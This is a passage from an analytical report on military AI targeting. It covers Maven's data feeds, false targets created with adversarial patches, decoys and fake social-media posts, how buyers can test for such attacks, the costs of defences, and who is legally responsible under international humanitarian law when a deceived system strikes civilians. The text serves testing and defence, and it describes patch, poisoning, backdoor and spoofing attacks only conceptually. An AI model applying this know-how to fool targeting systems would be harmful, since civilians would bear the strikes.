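When a system has many inputs, it may be hard to see that some of them come from the same source. Maven now takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to GZERO Media (2026), which interviewed the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. That number is a poor guide to how many independent sources there are for any one target, because ten feeds might carry the same satellite picture or summaries of the same intercepted call. Analysts can discount copies only if the software records where each item originated, including items that a language model has summarised or reworded.

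Manson also says that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that people's ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. Tracing a report to its origin takes time, and when nobody has that time, copied reports are more likely to be mistaken for separate ones.

### When the second sensor has been told the answer

A cue saves time by telling the next sensor where to look. It can also weaken the check, first through the size of the area searched. A radio direction finder might locate a transmitter only to within several hundred metres. If a camera searches that area and finds 50 harmless vehicles, each with a 5% chance of a false label, the chance that at least one looks like a launcher is

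1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The second sensor has a 5% chance of wrongly confirming any one object, but a 92% chance of wrongly confirming at least one object in the area. This assumes that errors are independent. Similar vehicles would probably cause correlated errors, which would make the true figure lower. Even so, "the camera found a launcher near the signal" means little without the number of objects the camera examined.

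Operators may also lower the second detector's threshold because they expect to find something. The farmer's truck scored 0.62, so the detector would not report it at a threshold of 0.75 but would at 0.50. Lowering the threshold can be reasonable when good evidence points to a target. But treating the resulting detection as independent support is a mistake, because it counts the radar's report twice, once in lowering the threshold and again in the final decision.

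Expectations can also mislead people who check a target by eye. One explanation for the shootdowns over Kuwait was that controllers had pointed the pilot at the wrong aircraft and he saw what he expected to see. Fingerprint examiners have made the same kind of error without a fighter pilot's time pressure. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Other FBI examiners, who already knew the first examiner's conclusion, checked the match and agreed, as did a court-appointed expert.

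Itiel Dror and two colleagues (2006) tested how much such knowledge can matter. They gave five fingerprint experts pairs of prints that the experts themselves had judged to match years earlier, but told them that the prints were the ones from the FBI's famous mistake. Four of the five no longer called them a match. The sample was tiny, and the false cue pushed the experts away from a match instead of towards one. But the experts were experienced, and the evidence was clear and had not changed.

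A targeting staff could reduce the problem by giving the second analyst the picture without the label, mixed with pictures of ordinary places. If the analyst also identifies the building as military, the agreement is stronger evidence. This takes extra people and time, and it works only when the picture shows what is in doubt. An analyst given an old picture of the Minab school without its label might have had no opinion about it.

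### When nobody counts the missing confirmation

If a second sensor looks for a target and fails to find it, that is evidence that the first sensor's alarm was false. In the worked example where decoys fool the second sensor only 5% of the time, it leaves 39.8 of the 58 alarms unconfirmed, and only 1.8 of those, or about 5%, are real targets. A commander who strikes the unconfirmed targets anyway, because the first sensor flagged them, loses most of the benefit of having a second sensor.

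A second sensor's failure to confirm a target is uninformative if the sensor could not observe the area properly. When cloud covers the area, for example, the chance that an alarm is real stays at 31%. Software loses this distinction if it records "not confirmed" both when the sensor had a clear view and found no target and when its view was blocked. An adversary may also prefer to block the second sensor with smoke or jamming, because that can be easier than deceiving it. Blocking the sensor makes the decoy more likely to work if the deployer's rules allow a strike on one sensor's evidence whenever the other is unavailable.

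The clearest wartime example of evidence given too little weight is the V-1 radio measurements, which the Germans dismissed because they trusted their agents. Something similar may have happened before the Minab strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN investigation in which three sources said that senior officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike. If so, the target went forward without a recent check. The optional image comparison that Albergotti describes has a related weakness, because a convincing false record contains no anomaly that would prompt reviewers to request it.

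Confidence in a target record should fall as the record ages. If 3% of sites change their use each year, about 26% of the records will be wrong after ten years without a fresh check, even if every one was right at the start. Some US target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. A rule that suspended old entries until somebody confirmed them would keep outdated records from being used as targets by default, but it would need staff to do the confirming. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, but also that he could already barely find people to fill targeting jobs in 2017.

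### Open-source information as a route for deception

Open-source information is anything the public can see, including maps, business listings, news and social media. US Central Command added more of it to targeting after Minab, where the school's public listings would have been an independent source. Targeting experts have also suggested automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and flagging conflicts for a person to examine.

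If a military uses public information only to stop or delay strikes, an adversary who fakes a clinic's listing at a missile depot might protect the depot. But if public posts can also help select targets, an adversary can use them to create false targets.

Maven generates targets by cross-referencing open-source information with closed sources such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases, according to Defense One (2026). The Ukrainian news site Hvylya, citing The Economist, gives an example in which an Iranian writes on Telegram that a missile launcher has passed the house. Maven matches the post with satellite data on emissions from military radios, and can then generate a target and recommend a weapon.

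The post and the radio signal support each other well if the post's writer is honest. But an adversary could write the post and also operate the radio. The signal could also be real but unrelated to the post, since military radios are common in a country at war. In either case, a picture of the street would be a better third check than more posts, as long as the analyst didn't just search the neighbourhood for any long truck.

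False posts also take little effort. An attacker has to get a patch to the place where the false target should appear, or hit a sensor with a laser, but can write a post from another country, repeat it from many accounts and delete it later. The rivals who allegedly misled US forces in Afghanistan had to persuade an American or an Afghan official to trust them. An anonymous account may have no reputation to lose, although a careful analyst will give it less weight for that reason.

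One alleged case suggests that a false social media post might be enough to prompt a strike, though the post was apparently an honest mistake. During the US air campaign in Yemen in 2025, an anonymous account on X identified a quarry as an underground Houthi base. Days later an air strike hit the site and killed eight people, according to 404 Media's *U.S. Denies Picking Bombing Targets From Random Twitter Accounts*. The account's owner apologised. A defence official would not say whether the United States had bombed the quarry, but denied that the military selects targets from such accounts.

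The strike came after the post, but that does not prove the post caused it. US analysts could have suspected the quarry independently, perhaps from the same satellite pictures that misled the account's owner. If they did use those pictures, the post and the military's assessment would have looked like two independent sources even though both were based on the same images.

No public evidence shows that an enemy has used false posts to make Maven nominate a target. The military could reduce the risk by letting recent anonymous posts prompt a search but never count as confirmation. Older information is safer because an adversary would have had to plant it before knowing it would be useful. If a school has appeared in local listings for years, those listings are strong evidence of civilian use. They should outweigh a dozen new posts about a launcher in its playground, which could all have come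 from one person.

Checks work best when the adversary cannot influence the second source. For example, analysts use satellite images to expose false ship positions broadcast over AIS. But the images don't help if the adversary has put a real object in the right place and lied only about what it is.

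## How can a buyer test for this weakness before fielding a system?

An army can test for this weakness by trying to deceive a targeting system before buying it. Ordinary accuracy tests count errors on scenes that nobody arranged to fool the detector, so a detector can pass them and still label most buses as rocket launchers when the buses have the right pattern on their roofs.

Suppose testers show a detector 200 launchers and 9,800 harmless objects. It finds 190 launchers and mislabels 10 harmless objects as launchers, so its overall accuracy is 99.8%. The testers then add 50 buses with adversarial patches, and the detector labels 30 of them as launchers. The attack works on 60% of the buses, but overall accuracy falls only to 99.5%.

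The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a starker example. A model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack would be 99.99999% accurate but useless. The guidebook recommends also measuring precision, the share of reported targets that are real, and recall, the share of real targets that the system finds. In the bus example, recall stays at 95% and precision falls from 95% to 83%. If the testers had added 500 buses instead of 50, precision would have fallen to 38%, although the detector would be no easier to fool. The guidebook also warns that both measures ignore the harmless objects a system correctly leaves alone, and can mislead when those objects matter to the mission.

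### What to measure

A test for this weakness should report the induced false-positive rate, which is the share of deliberate attempts that produce a false target. For a class *c*, such as "rocket launcher", it is

r(c) = k / n

where *n* is the number of attempts to make the system report that class and *k* is the number that succeed at the threshold used in operations. A rate measured at a threshold of 0.90 would be little use to a force that sets it at 0.50.

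A buyer needs a separate attack success rate for each dangerous class of object, each sensor and each range of distances. Mistaking something for a launcher may lead to a missile strike, unlike mistaking it for a kite, and a pattern that works close up may be invisible from farther away. For video, a whole pass by the drone should count as one attempt, rather than a single frame.

Testers also need controls. If the detector flags 5% of plain buses and 60% of patterned ones, the pattern accounts for 55 of those 60 percentage points. A third set of buses, with plain, bright panels of the same size, would show whether the computed pattern matters or any bright panel would have the same effect. The APRICOT experiment lacked this comparison.

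The test should then follow each false target through the later checks. Of 100 patterned buses, the detector might report 60 as targets, a second sensor might confirm 30 of those, and reviewers might approve six. The buyer needs all three figures because the final rate of 6% may depend on reviewers having five minutes for each picture, when in a war they might have one. Reviewers in the test should not know which targets are false, and should see them about as rarely as they would in service. The experiments on automation bias and visual search suggest that people check less well when they trust the machine or seldom find an error.

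An average over several attacks can hide the most effective one. Suppose testers try ten patterns 30 times each. Nine never work, and the tenth works 12 times. The average success rate is 4%, but an adversary who has also tested the patterns will use the tenth, which succeeds 40% of the time. The best of ten results may be partly due to luck, so the testers should retest that pattern in fresh trials before reporting its rate.

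### How many trials

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of getting no false target in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials, none producing a false target | Highest true rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
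| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single false target in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the false-target rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%. Even a 1% rate may be too high, because an adversary who sets out 50 patterned objects, each with an independent 1% chance of fooling the system, has about a 40% chance that at least one works.

Measuring a separate failure rate for each condition also takes many more trials. If testers divide 300 trials evenly among five distances and two sensors, each combination gets 30. Even if the system never fails in those 30, its true failure rate for that combination could be as high as 9.5%. Testers would need 3,000 trials without a failure to lower that limit to 1% for all ten combinations.

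Repeated photographs of the same pattern count for less than they seem to, because a pattern that fails once will probably fail again. If testers take *m* photographs of each pattern, the effective number of trials is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where *ρ* measures how alike the results for one pattern are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten patterns, 30 photographs of each and a *ρ* of 0.3, the 300 photographs are worth about 31 independent trials, and a clean result allows a true rate of about 9%. More patterns would help much more than more photographs.

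A buyer can run thousands of extra trials in computer simulation. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends simulation for finding rare failures, with live tests to confirm that it matches reality. The guidebook also warns that a simulation may leave out real-world features that a model is sensitive to. Woo and Lee ran into this problem when the patch that worked best in their simulation did not work best outdoors.

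However many trials the testers run, the results cover only the attacks they tried. After 300 independent attempts with named patterns at specified distances, a buyer could report that none produced a false launcher. That would not show that the system cannot be fooled, because a new pattern could work the first time.

### What attackers find hard in the field

Testers can try only some attacks, so they need to know which ones an enemy could really use. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues studied this for RAND, a US research organisation, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They drove a Jeep, with and without printed patches on it, through scrub and desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They had full knowledge of the three detectors they attacked.

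When the team pasted the patches into image files, detection rates fell to nearly zero. In the field, the patches stopped working once the drone climbed above about 100 feet, because its camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. The researchers concluded that a patch might have to be as large as a football field to work against aircraft at realistic distances. They judged that attacks meant to hide objects posed less risk to the US military than academic papers implied, and that cheaper methods without AI often worked better.

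The study covered only hiding and left false targets to future work. None of its detectors had a "Jeep" class, two were not designed for desert, and one often misclassified the Jeep as a building even without a patch. Some of the findings apply to false targets, but others are reversed.

Both attacks need a large pattern, because a detector cannot respond to details that the camera does not record. A patch on a bus roof is therefore unlikely to fool a detector on a high-flying aircraft with a similar camera. An army cannot fit a pattern the size of a football field on a moving tank, but it could paint a large pattern on the ground to attract a missile. Nobody in the study tried this.

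As with traffic signs, an attack that creates a false target may need to work in far fewer video frames than one that hides a real vehicle. At 30 frames per second, a patch that hides a vehicle in 99% of frames still fails about once every 3.3 seconds, which the RAND team considered often enough for good software to track the vehicle. If frames are independent, a pattern meant to create a false target could fail in 99% of them and still produce a false label about every 3.3 seconds.

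Zhang and colleagues recommend a defence with a similar drawback: running several detectors on enlarged and reduced copies of each picture. A patch is unlikely to work at every size, so a hidden vehicle will probably show up in at least one copy. But if the software reports anything that any detector finds, a false target has to fool only one of them. The researchers also suggest sending disagreements to a person, which avoids this problem but gives reviewers more work.

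The results on secrecy apply only partly. On a public set of small everyday pictures, attacks cut a classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8% with full knowledge of the model, and to 18% with no knowledge of its design or training data. The attacker's substitute training pictures came from the same public set, which may explain why lacking that knowledge weakened the attacks so little. Any wrong label counted as a success, so these figures don't show how often an attacker could get the label "launcher".

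The team reproduced one attack that makes software produce a false output chosen by the attacker. They altered a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that transcription software produced "continue forward", while people noticed no difference. The attack required full knowledge of the software and failed when the recording was sent by radio.

A false target may not work for long because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the deployer can retrain the model on each false alarm.

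Based on the study, a buyer should include ordinary decoys in the test, since an enemy has little reason to compute a pattern if an inflatable launcher fools the system. Testers should also run attacks themselves instead of relying on published success rates. The RAND team could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that their inventors had shown only the best examples.

### US rules and guidance

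The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 text as the latest version, and no later revision is publicly known.

The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". This clearly covers an autonomous gun that mistakes a villager for a soldier. It is less clear whether the definition covers a strike ordered by a commander who studies a patterned bus and believes it is a launcher, because the commander did intend to hit that object.

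The directive covers false targets, although it has no separate term for them. It lists spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. Weapons must work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and those that use AI must withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. Tests must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the system with new data, which would help after an enemy reveals a new kind of false target.

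The directive requires programmes to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and it explicitly rejects removing all risk by never firing. It sets no maximum error rate, so someone has to choose one for each weapon.

Some systems that could produce a false target fall outside these rules. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a surveillance drone whose detector mislabels a farmer's truck, even if another aircraft then bombed the truck. Certain weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles under an operator's supervision must be tested, but they do not need the additional review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons do. Several of the friendly-fire losses since 2003 occurred in air defence.

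The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled systems, gives more detailed rules. Tests of how well a system survives attack must include data poisoning and evasion. The manual defines evasion as any deliberate attempt to get around a system's purpose or make it produce inaccurate results, which is broader than many researchers' use of the word to mean hiding from a detector. The definition therefore covers attacks that create a false launcher. A test team could still satisfy the wording with hiding attacks alone, because the manual does not single out attacks that create targets. It requires teams to measure accuracy, precision and recall, and leaves it to each programme to add measures that suit its mission.

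The manual requires a set of test data that the developers never see. Testers should also keep some of their attack patterns secret, because a vendor that knows the patterns can train the model to ignore them, and the system may then pass without being any safer against new ones. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI, so it probably leaves out many vision-language models.

In March 2025, the US standards agency NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on AI that gives testers a common vocabulary, but it is voluntary and sets no pass mark. It covers both poisoning and evasion. It describes evasion as changing a model's answer to a class of the attacker's choice, which includes making the model label something else a "launcher" as well as making it mislabel a real one. Its account of evasion centres on small changes to an input, which fits an adversarial patch better than an inflatable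 tank.

Guidance has improved since *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023) described the evaluation of a model's vulnerabilities as a gap in testing practice. The Pentagon has since published the AI guidebook and, in September 2025, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). The guidance may be hard to apply. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that issued the manual cut to 46 staff, about half its previous size. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports on a memo meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval process for weapons that destroy drones. Faster approval could leave less time for tests with decoys, which the war in Ukraine has shown to be a common threat.

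Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. In June 2026, U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced *S. 4697* (2026), a bill on design and safety requirements for such weapons.

### Red-team programmes

A red team, which plays the enemy, can already do part of this testing with Armory, free software that can count the objects a detector invents in each picture separately from those it misses or mislabels. Armory came from GARD, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded from about 2020 to develop defences against deceptive inputs and ways of testing them. GARD also distributed MITRE's APRICOT photographs, but these show household objects, not weapons.

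DARPA's later programme, SABER, began in 2025 and moves from research models to military equipment. It aims to build a red team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions. DARPA does not appear to have published any success rates from it, so outsiders cannot judge how often a fielded detector reports a false target. Secrecy would be understandable, since an enemy could use published rates to choose which system to attack.

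Buyers outside the United States may have only the access the vendor allows. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, even the US government sometimes cannot examine or query a model separately from the rest of a system. Testers can then attack only the whole product, which makes it harder to find the most dangerous pattern. A buyer who wants a white-box test should write access to the model and its training data into the contract before paying the vendor.

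### What defences cost

A defence that removes false targets may also make the system miss real ones, so testers should measure each defence on both patterned objects and ordinary targets, at the same threshold. The invented figures below illustrate this with 100 real launchers and 100 false ones.

| Defence | Real launchers found | False launchers reported | Real launchers lost per false one removed |
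|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 60 | – |
| Higher threshold | 70 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Retraining on similar patterns | 87 | 15 | 0.07 |
| Second sensor, patterns that fool only the camera | 81 | 3 | 0.16 |
| Second sensor, decoys that fool both | 81 | 48 | 0.75 |

The second sensor rejects nine real launchers in both cases, but it removes 57 false ones in the first and only 12 in the second. The trade-off between rejecting real launchers and removing false ones therefore depends on the attack.

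Published results rarely show how a retrained detector performs both with and without the attack. Zhang and colleagues simulated metal corner reflectors on vehicles in radar images, which lowered a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on such images restored the score to 56%, but they did not report how it then performed on vehicles without reflectors, where its accuracy may have fallen. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene did not change the original score. This is mildly reassuring about crude false targets, although an adversary would place them more carefully.

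The researchers' other defences had larger drawbacks. Scrambling the pixels before they reached the model made attacks much less effective but reduced accuracy by 20%. The researchers also split the training data among three models, so that the deployer could replace one if an enemy stole it. Each model had less training data and was less accurate under a black-box attack, at 10 to 12% instead of 18%.

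Adversarial training, which Alhajjar recommends, trains a model on deceptive examples with their correct labels. In an experiment on small everyday pictures, Aleksander Madry and colleagues (2018) found that it raised accuracy under a strong attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. Later methods have narrowed this gap. The attacks in that experiment could cause any wrong label, so a buyer would still have to measure how many false launcher detections the training prevents and how many real launchers it causes the model to miss.

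A detector trained to spot adversarial patches, like the one MITRE tested on APRICOT, seems to avoid this drawback because it leaves the main model unchanged. But if the software deletes every target that carries a patch, an adversary can hide real launchers by putting patches on them, much as false lidar points made CARLO reject real cars. A test of this defence therefore needs to include both launchers and buses that carry patches.

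## Who is legally responsible when a deceived system strikes the wrong thing?

A new deception may still fool a system that has passed every test, and the resulting strike may kill civilians. The side that fired will probably blame the deception, while the side responsible for the deception can argue that it did not carry out the strike. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, binds both sides, but lawyers disagree about which one counts as the attacker.

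### Ruses and their limits

Deceiving an enemy is generally lawful. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, allows "ruses of war" and gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. Ukraine's wooden rocket launchers were a clear case of such a ruse. An expert manual on air and missile warfare, which Kwik cites, adds false electronic, optical and acoustic signals to the list. Adversarial patches and replayed radar echoes fit that description well.

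A ruse becomes unlawful if it breaks another rule of IHL. Four articles of the Protocol set the main limits:

- Article 48 requires each side to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and to direct its operations only against military objectives.
- Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks not directed at a specific military objective and attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm.
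- Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in every military operation. Anyone planning an attack must also do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.
- Article 58 requires each side to protect the civilians under its own control from the dangers of military operations, as far as feasible.

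The United States has not joined the Protocol. But Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the duty to verify targets as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

Whether a trick counts as an attack matters because only an attacker has the full set of duties. Suppose a trick would save 50 soldiers but would probably get five civilians killed. If it is an attack, whoever uses it must judge whether five deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and must look for ways to reduce them. If it is only a countermeasure, they don't have to make that comparison, although the duty of constant care still rules out a trick that would obviously send a weapon into a crowded street. One side's breach never frees the other from its own duties, so a single strike can put both sides in the wrong.

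### Perfidy

Article 37 of the Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, intending to betray that belief. For example, a soldier commits perfidy by pretending to be a civilian to get close enough to shoot.

The ban on perfidy fits attacks that hide real targets better than attacks that create false ones. If soldiers wear a pattern that makes an autonomous tank label them as Red Cross staff, then walk up to the tank and destroy it, they have abused a protected status. An induced false positive makes a bus or a villager look like a legitimate target. Whoever plants the pattern wants the enemy to fire, so there is no promise of protection to betray. In the Lieber Institute's story, using the turtle figurines breaks the ban on attacking civilians instead.

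Even for hiding attacks, it is unclear whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine. Kwik thinks the enemy in Article 37 must be a human, because a machine only executes its program. He finds the case for perfidy stronger when a human operator sees the false label and calls off a strike. The soldiers using the pattern may also not know which label it produces. If they can see only that the tank ignores them, a prosecutor would struggle to show that they meant to pose as the Red Cross.

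### When does a trick become an attack?

Under Article 49, an attack is an act of violence against the adversary, whether offensive or defensive. A banner is not violent in itself, but neither is computer code, and lawyers who deal with cyber operations look at their effects instead. According to CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, Denmark counts a cyber operation as an attack if those who launch it can reasonably expect it to cause injury, death or physical damage. This includes foreseeable secondary effects, such as deaths caused by disabling a military air traffic control system.

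*Scenario 27*, from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, analyses invented cases of missiles that change course in flight. It lists Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States as also counting indirect effects. The positions it cites date from 2013 to 2021 and mostly concern hacking. No government appears to have published a position on adversarial patterns in 2025 or 2026.

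Some cases are easy. If a hacker takes over a drone and shoots civilians with it, the hacker is the attacker. If a tank crew obeys a crude false radio order to open fire and kills people in a market, Kwik expects most of us to blame the crew. A pattern that makes the system mislabel a building lies between these cases, because the deployer still launches the weapon and the adversary influences only where it goes.

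The most detailed rules for partial control come from Dinstein and Dahl (2020), in the *Oslo Manual on Select Topics of the Law of Armed Conflict*. They record what a group of experts agreed, and they do not bind states. Rule 45 makes anyone who seizes control of a weapon responsible for its use, according to how much control they have and for how long. The commentary then covers a hacker who interferes without taking over completely:

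- Chosen target: the hacker knowingly or intentionally makes the weapon strike a target, or a category of targets, of the hacker's choice. The hacker is responsible for the consequences.
- Intended harm: the hacker wants the weapon to hit civilians or to strike indiscriminately. Again, the hacker is responsible.
- Foreseeable harm: the interference foreseeably makes the enemy's attacks indiscriminate. The hacker has probably breached the duty of constant care and the duty to protect civilians under Article 58.

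Kwik takes "foreseeable harm" to cover an adversary who foresees indiscriminate strikes but does not intend them. He concludes that the deployer remains the attacker in that case, because the commentary mentions only the general duties, not an attacker's duties. The commentary's wording is less clear than his summary, since it refers back to the circumstances of "intended harm". The experts also had hackers in mind, so the rules apply only by analogy to someone who hangs up a banner, which changes what the camera sees without touching the software.

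William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, uses the word "parry" for an act that turns violence away from its intended object. In his view, someone who parries a missile doesn't become the attacker, wherever it lands, because they aren't taking it over to use as their own weapon. He returned to the question in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), a response to Kwik's new research project on defences against military AI. Boothby sees a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of an incoming weapon and uses it against the state that fired it. If it only deflects the weapon, without aiming it at anything else, the state that fired it remains the attacker. He expects many cases in between to be difficult and hopes Kwik's project will clarify them.

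Under Kwik's test, a trick is an attack if the adversary could foresee that it would cause death, injury or damage, even if the adversary wanted only to waste the deployer's weapons. Kwik, Boothby and the Oslo Manual (as Kwik reads it) would all hold an adversary responsible for deliberately turning a weapon on civilians, but only Kwik gives an attacker's duties to an adversary who foresees indiscriminate strikes without intending them.

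His reason is that even a careful deployer may be unable to notice a hidden pattern before the weapon fires. If the deployer alone had to take precautions against the pattern's effects, nobody who knew about the danger would have a duty to assess it. The adversary knows about the danger and can move the pattern or wait until the street is empty.

Foreseeability also limits the test. Kwik imagines an adversary who poisons a system's training data a month before its planned use, so that it fires more readily. The adversary cannot know where the system will go or who will be nearby, so Kwik doubts that the poisoning is an attack, though it may breach the duty of constant care. A backdoor is much more likely to count as an attack, because the adversary chooses when and where it takes effect. Kwik's Lieber Institute article adds a case where the test is harder to apply, in which an adversary slips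 false members into a drone swarm and neither side can predict what the swarm will then do.

### Banners on apartment blocks

Suppose a deployer's drones search an enemy-held city for ammunition depots and strike the buildings that their detector labels as depots. The adversary discovers that a certain banner produces this label and hangs copies on ten apartment blocks. Its officers want the drones to waste their weapons. Empty blocks would serve this purpose equally well, but the officers know that families live in these. The drones hit three blocks and kill 40 people.

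Under Kwik's test, using the banners counts as an attack because the officers could foresee the deaths. They had an attacker's duty to check what the drones would hit, and they knew the drones would hit people's homes.

The Oslo Manual could lead to the same answer for a different reason. Under the manual, a hacker who knowingly directs a weapon at a chosen target is responsible for the result, and an officer who decides where to hang a banner comes close to choosing the target. The officers could reply that they were placing decoys, not choosing targets, and that they never wanted the drones to hit anyone. Boothby's approach also leaves the case open, because the banners draw fire away from real depots, as a parry does, but also draw it to particular buildings.

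The three views differ more clearly if the adversary doesn't choose the buildings. Suppose it gives away 500 of the banners as free sunshades without knowing where people will hang them.

| View | Attacker if the adversary picks the ten blocks | Attacker if it gives the banners away |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo Manual, as Kwik reads it | Probably the adversary | The deployer, though the adversary probably breaches constant care |
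| Boothby's parry | Unsettled | The deployer |
| Kwik | The adversary | The adversary, if it could foresee that some banners would hang on homes |

The adversary has probably broken the law in every cell of the table. Even where the deployer remains the attacker, the adversary has endangered people it was required to protect under Article 58. The views differ on which rule it broke, whether it had to weigh the civilian deaths against the military gain, and how easily a court could treat its conduct as the war crime of attacking civilians.

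An attack must also be "against the adversary", but the families in this example live in a city that the adversary itself controls. The CCDCOE considers a similar case, in which a state hacks an enemy missile and knowingly steers it into a neighbourhood on its own territory. The CCDCOE concludes that this is not an attack under Article 49, because it is directed at the state's own people, but that the state has violated their right to life under human rights law. On this reasoning, the deployer would be the only attacker in the banner case, whatever the adversary foresaw.

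Tsvetelina van Benthem's *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021) draws a similar line between sending a missile back towards the enemy, which is an attack, and sending it towards people under one's own control, which raises the question of how IHL and human rights law interact. The result would change if agents hung the banners in a city that the deployer held. It would also change for the turtles, because the villagers lived under the deployer's occupation.

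Britain's deception over the V-1s, a generation before the Protocol, shows why this part of the definition matters. MI5 could foresee that its false reports would keep bombs falling on south London. If foreseeable harm alone made a party the attacker, Britain would count as having attacked its own suburbs, which is hard to accept. Kwik does not address this consequence.

### Objections to the foreseeable-harm test

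Kwik's test depends on what the adversary knew, which is hard to prove because commanders seldom write down that they expect a trick to kill civilians. Boothby has made the same point about distinctions based on intent. Kwik replies that courts already infer a person's state of mind from evidence, and that here the technique is evidence. If a backdoor activates only on a signal that its author controls, the author almost certainly wanted the result. In the banner case, investigators could look at where the banners were placed. Ten on occupied homes and none on the empty warehouses next door would be hard to explain as an accident.

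He accepts that the evidence will often be missing, secret or deliberately hidden, but answers that the test is mainly for people who want to obey the law and need to know beforehand whether their trick is an attack. That is a fair defence of the test as guidance for military lawyers. The test offers much less to the victims of an adversary who, like the one in the turtle story, would never have asked whether the trick was an attack.

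The deployer also holds most of the evidence and has a motive to misuse it. If its detector mislabels a building without enemy interference, the deployer could still claim that an enemy planted a deceptive pattern. The enemy could not see the detector's records, so it could not easily disprove the claim.

Kwik argues that even if the person who hung the banner is the attacker, the army whose drone killed 40 people still has responsibilities. An army that deploys such systems must take constant care, keep checking that they work, make them resistant to deception, and step in when they start to endanger civilians. He limits this responsibility to deceptions that the army could foresee and identify.

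That limit excuses less as these attacks become better known. In 2016, a deployer could have said it had never heard of a printed pattern that creates a false target. After the MIT turtle, APRICOT and a US directive that requires tests against spoofing, no modern army can say that. It may still be unable to foresee a particular pattern, but it can foresee that an enemy will try one and plan its checks accordingly.

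A third difficulty is that Kwik's reasoning is hard to confine to AI. Suppose the adversary parks an inflatable launcher beside the apartment block instead of hanging a banner on it. The danger to the families is the same and just as foreseeable. A good inflatable is also harder to recognise than most adversarial patches, which tend to be gaudy. If hanging the banner counts as an attack because the deployer cannot see through the trick, placing the inflatable should count as one too. Yet Article 37 lists decoys as lawful ruses, and most lawyers would look first at Article 58, which requires each side to keep military objectives away from crowded areas where it can. Kwik's framework covers only tricks that exploit machine learning, so he didn't have to settle this.

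### What the deployer must still do

The deployer's duties begin before a system enters service. Article 36 requires states that have joined the Protocol to review new weapons. Under the Oslo Manual, the reviewer asks whether a weapon's design and planned use allow its users to follow the rules on targeting, not whether it will comply on every occasion. A force could therefore approve a secretly poisoned model in good faith. Kwik finds it harder to excuse a force that trained the model on data from unsafe sources, and notes that even the Pentagon has relied on gig workers to label data for drones.

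Monitoring continues once the system is in use. A person who supervises an autonomous weapon must stop it if it is about to hit a civilian. The Oslo Manual warns that someone who watches too many weapons at once may be unable to supervise them properly, so a force that relies on that person to comply with the law risks breaking it. In the banner case, the first strike might be excusable. After the first block collapses and rescuers carry out children, the deployer has good reason to suspend the drones, and the second and third strikes become much harder to defend.

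It is less clear whether the deployer has a legal duty to protect a weapon from interference. According to the CCDCOE analysis, Article 57 can plausibly be read to impose one, at least as far as protection is realistically possible, but states have not explicitly accepted it. If the duty covers hacking, it would be odd for it to exclude printed patterns, which work without access to the weapon.

Many people on the deployer's side can be held responsible. Under Rule 44 of the Oslo Manual, everyone involved in an operation has legal duties that match their role. For a remotely piloted aircraft, this includes the operator, the commander, the people who prepared the software and loaded the data, and the lawyers who gave advice. Negligence is likely to bring military discipline. Gross negligence, recklessness or intent may bring criminal charges, depending on the consequences.

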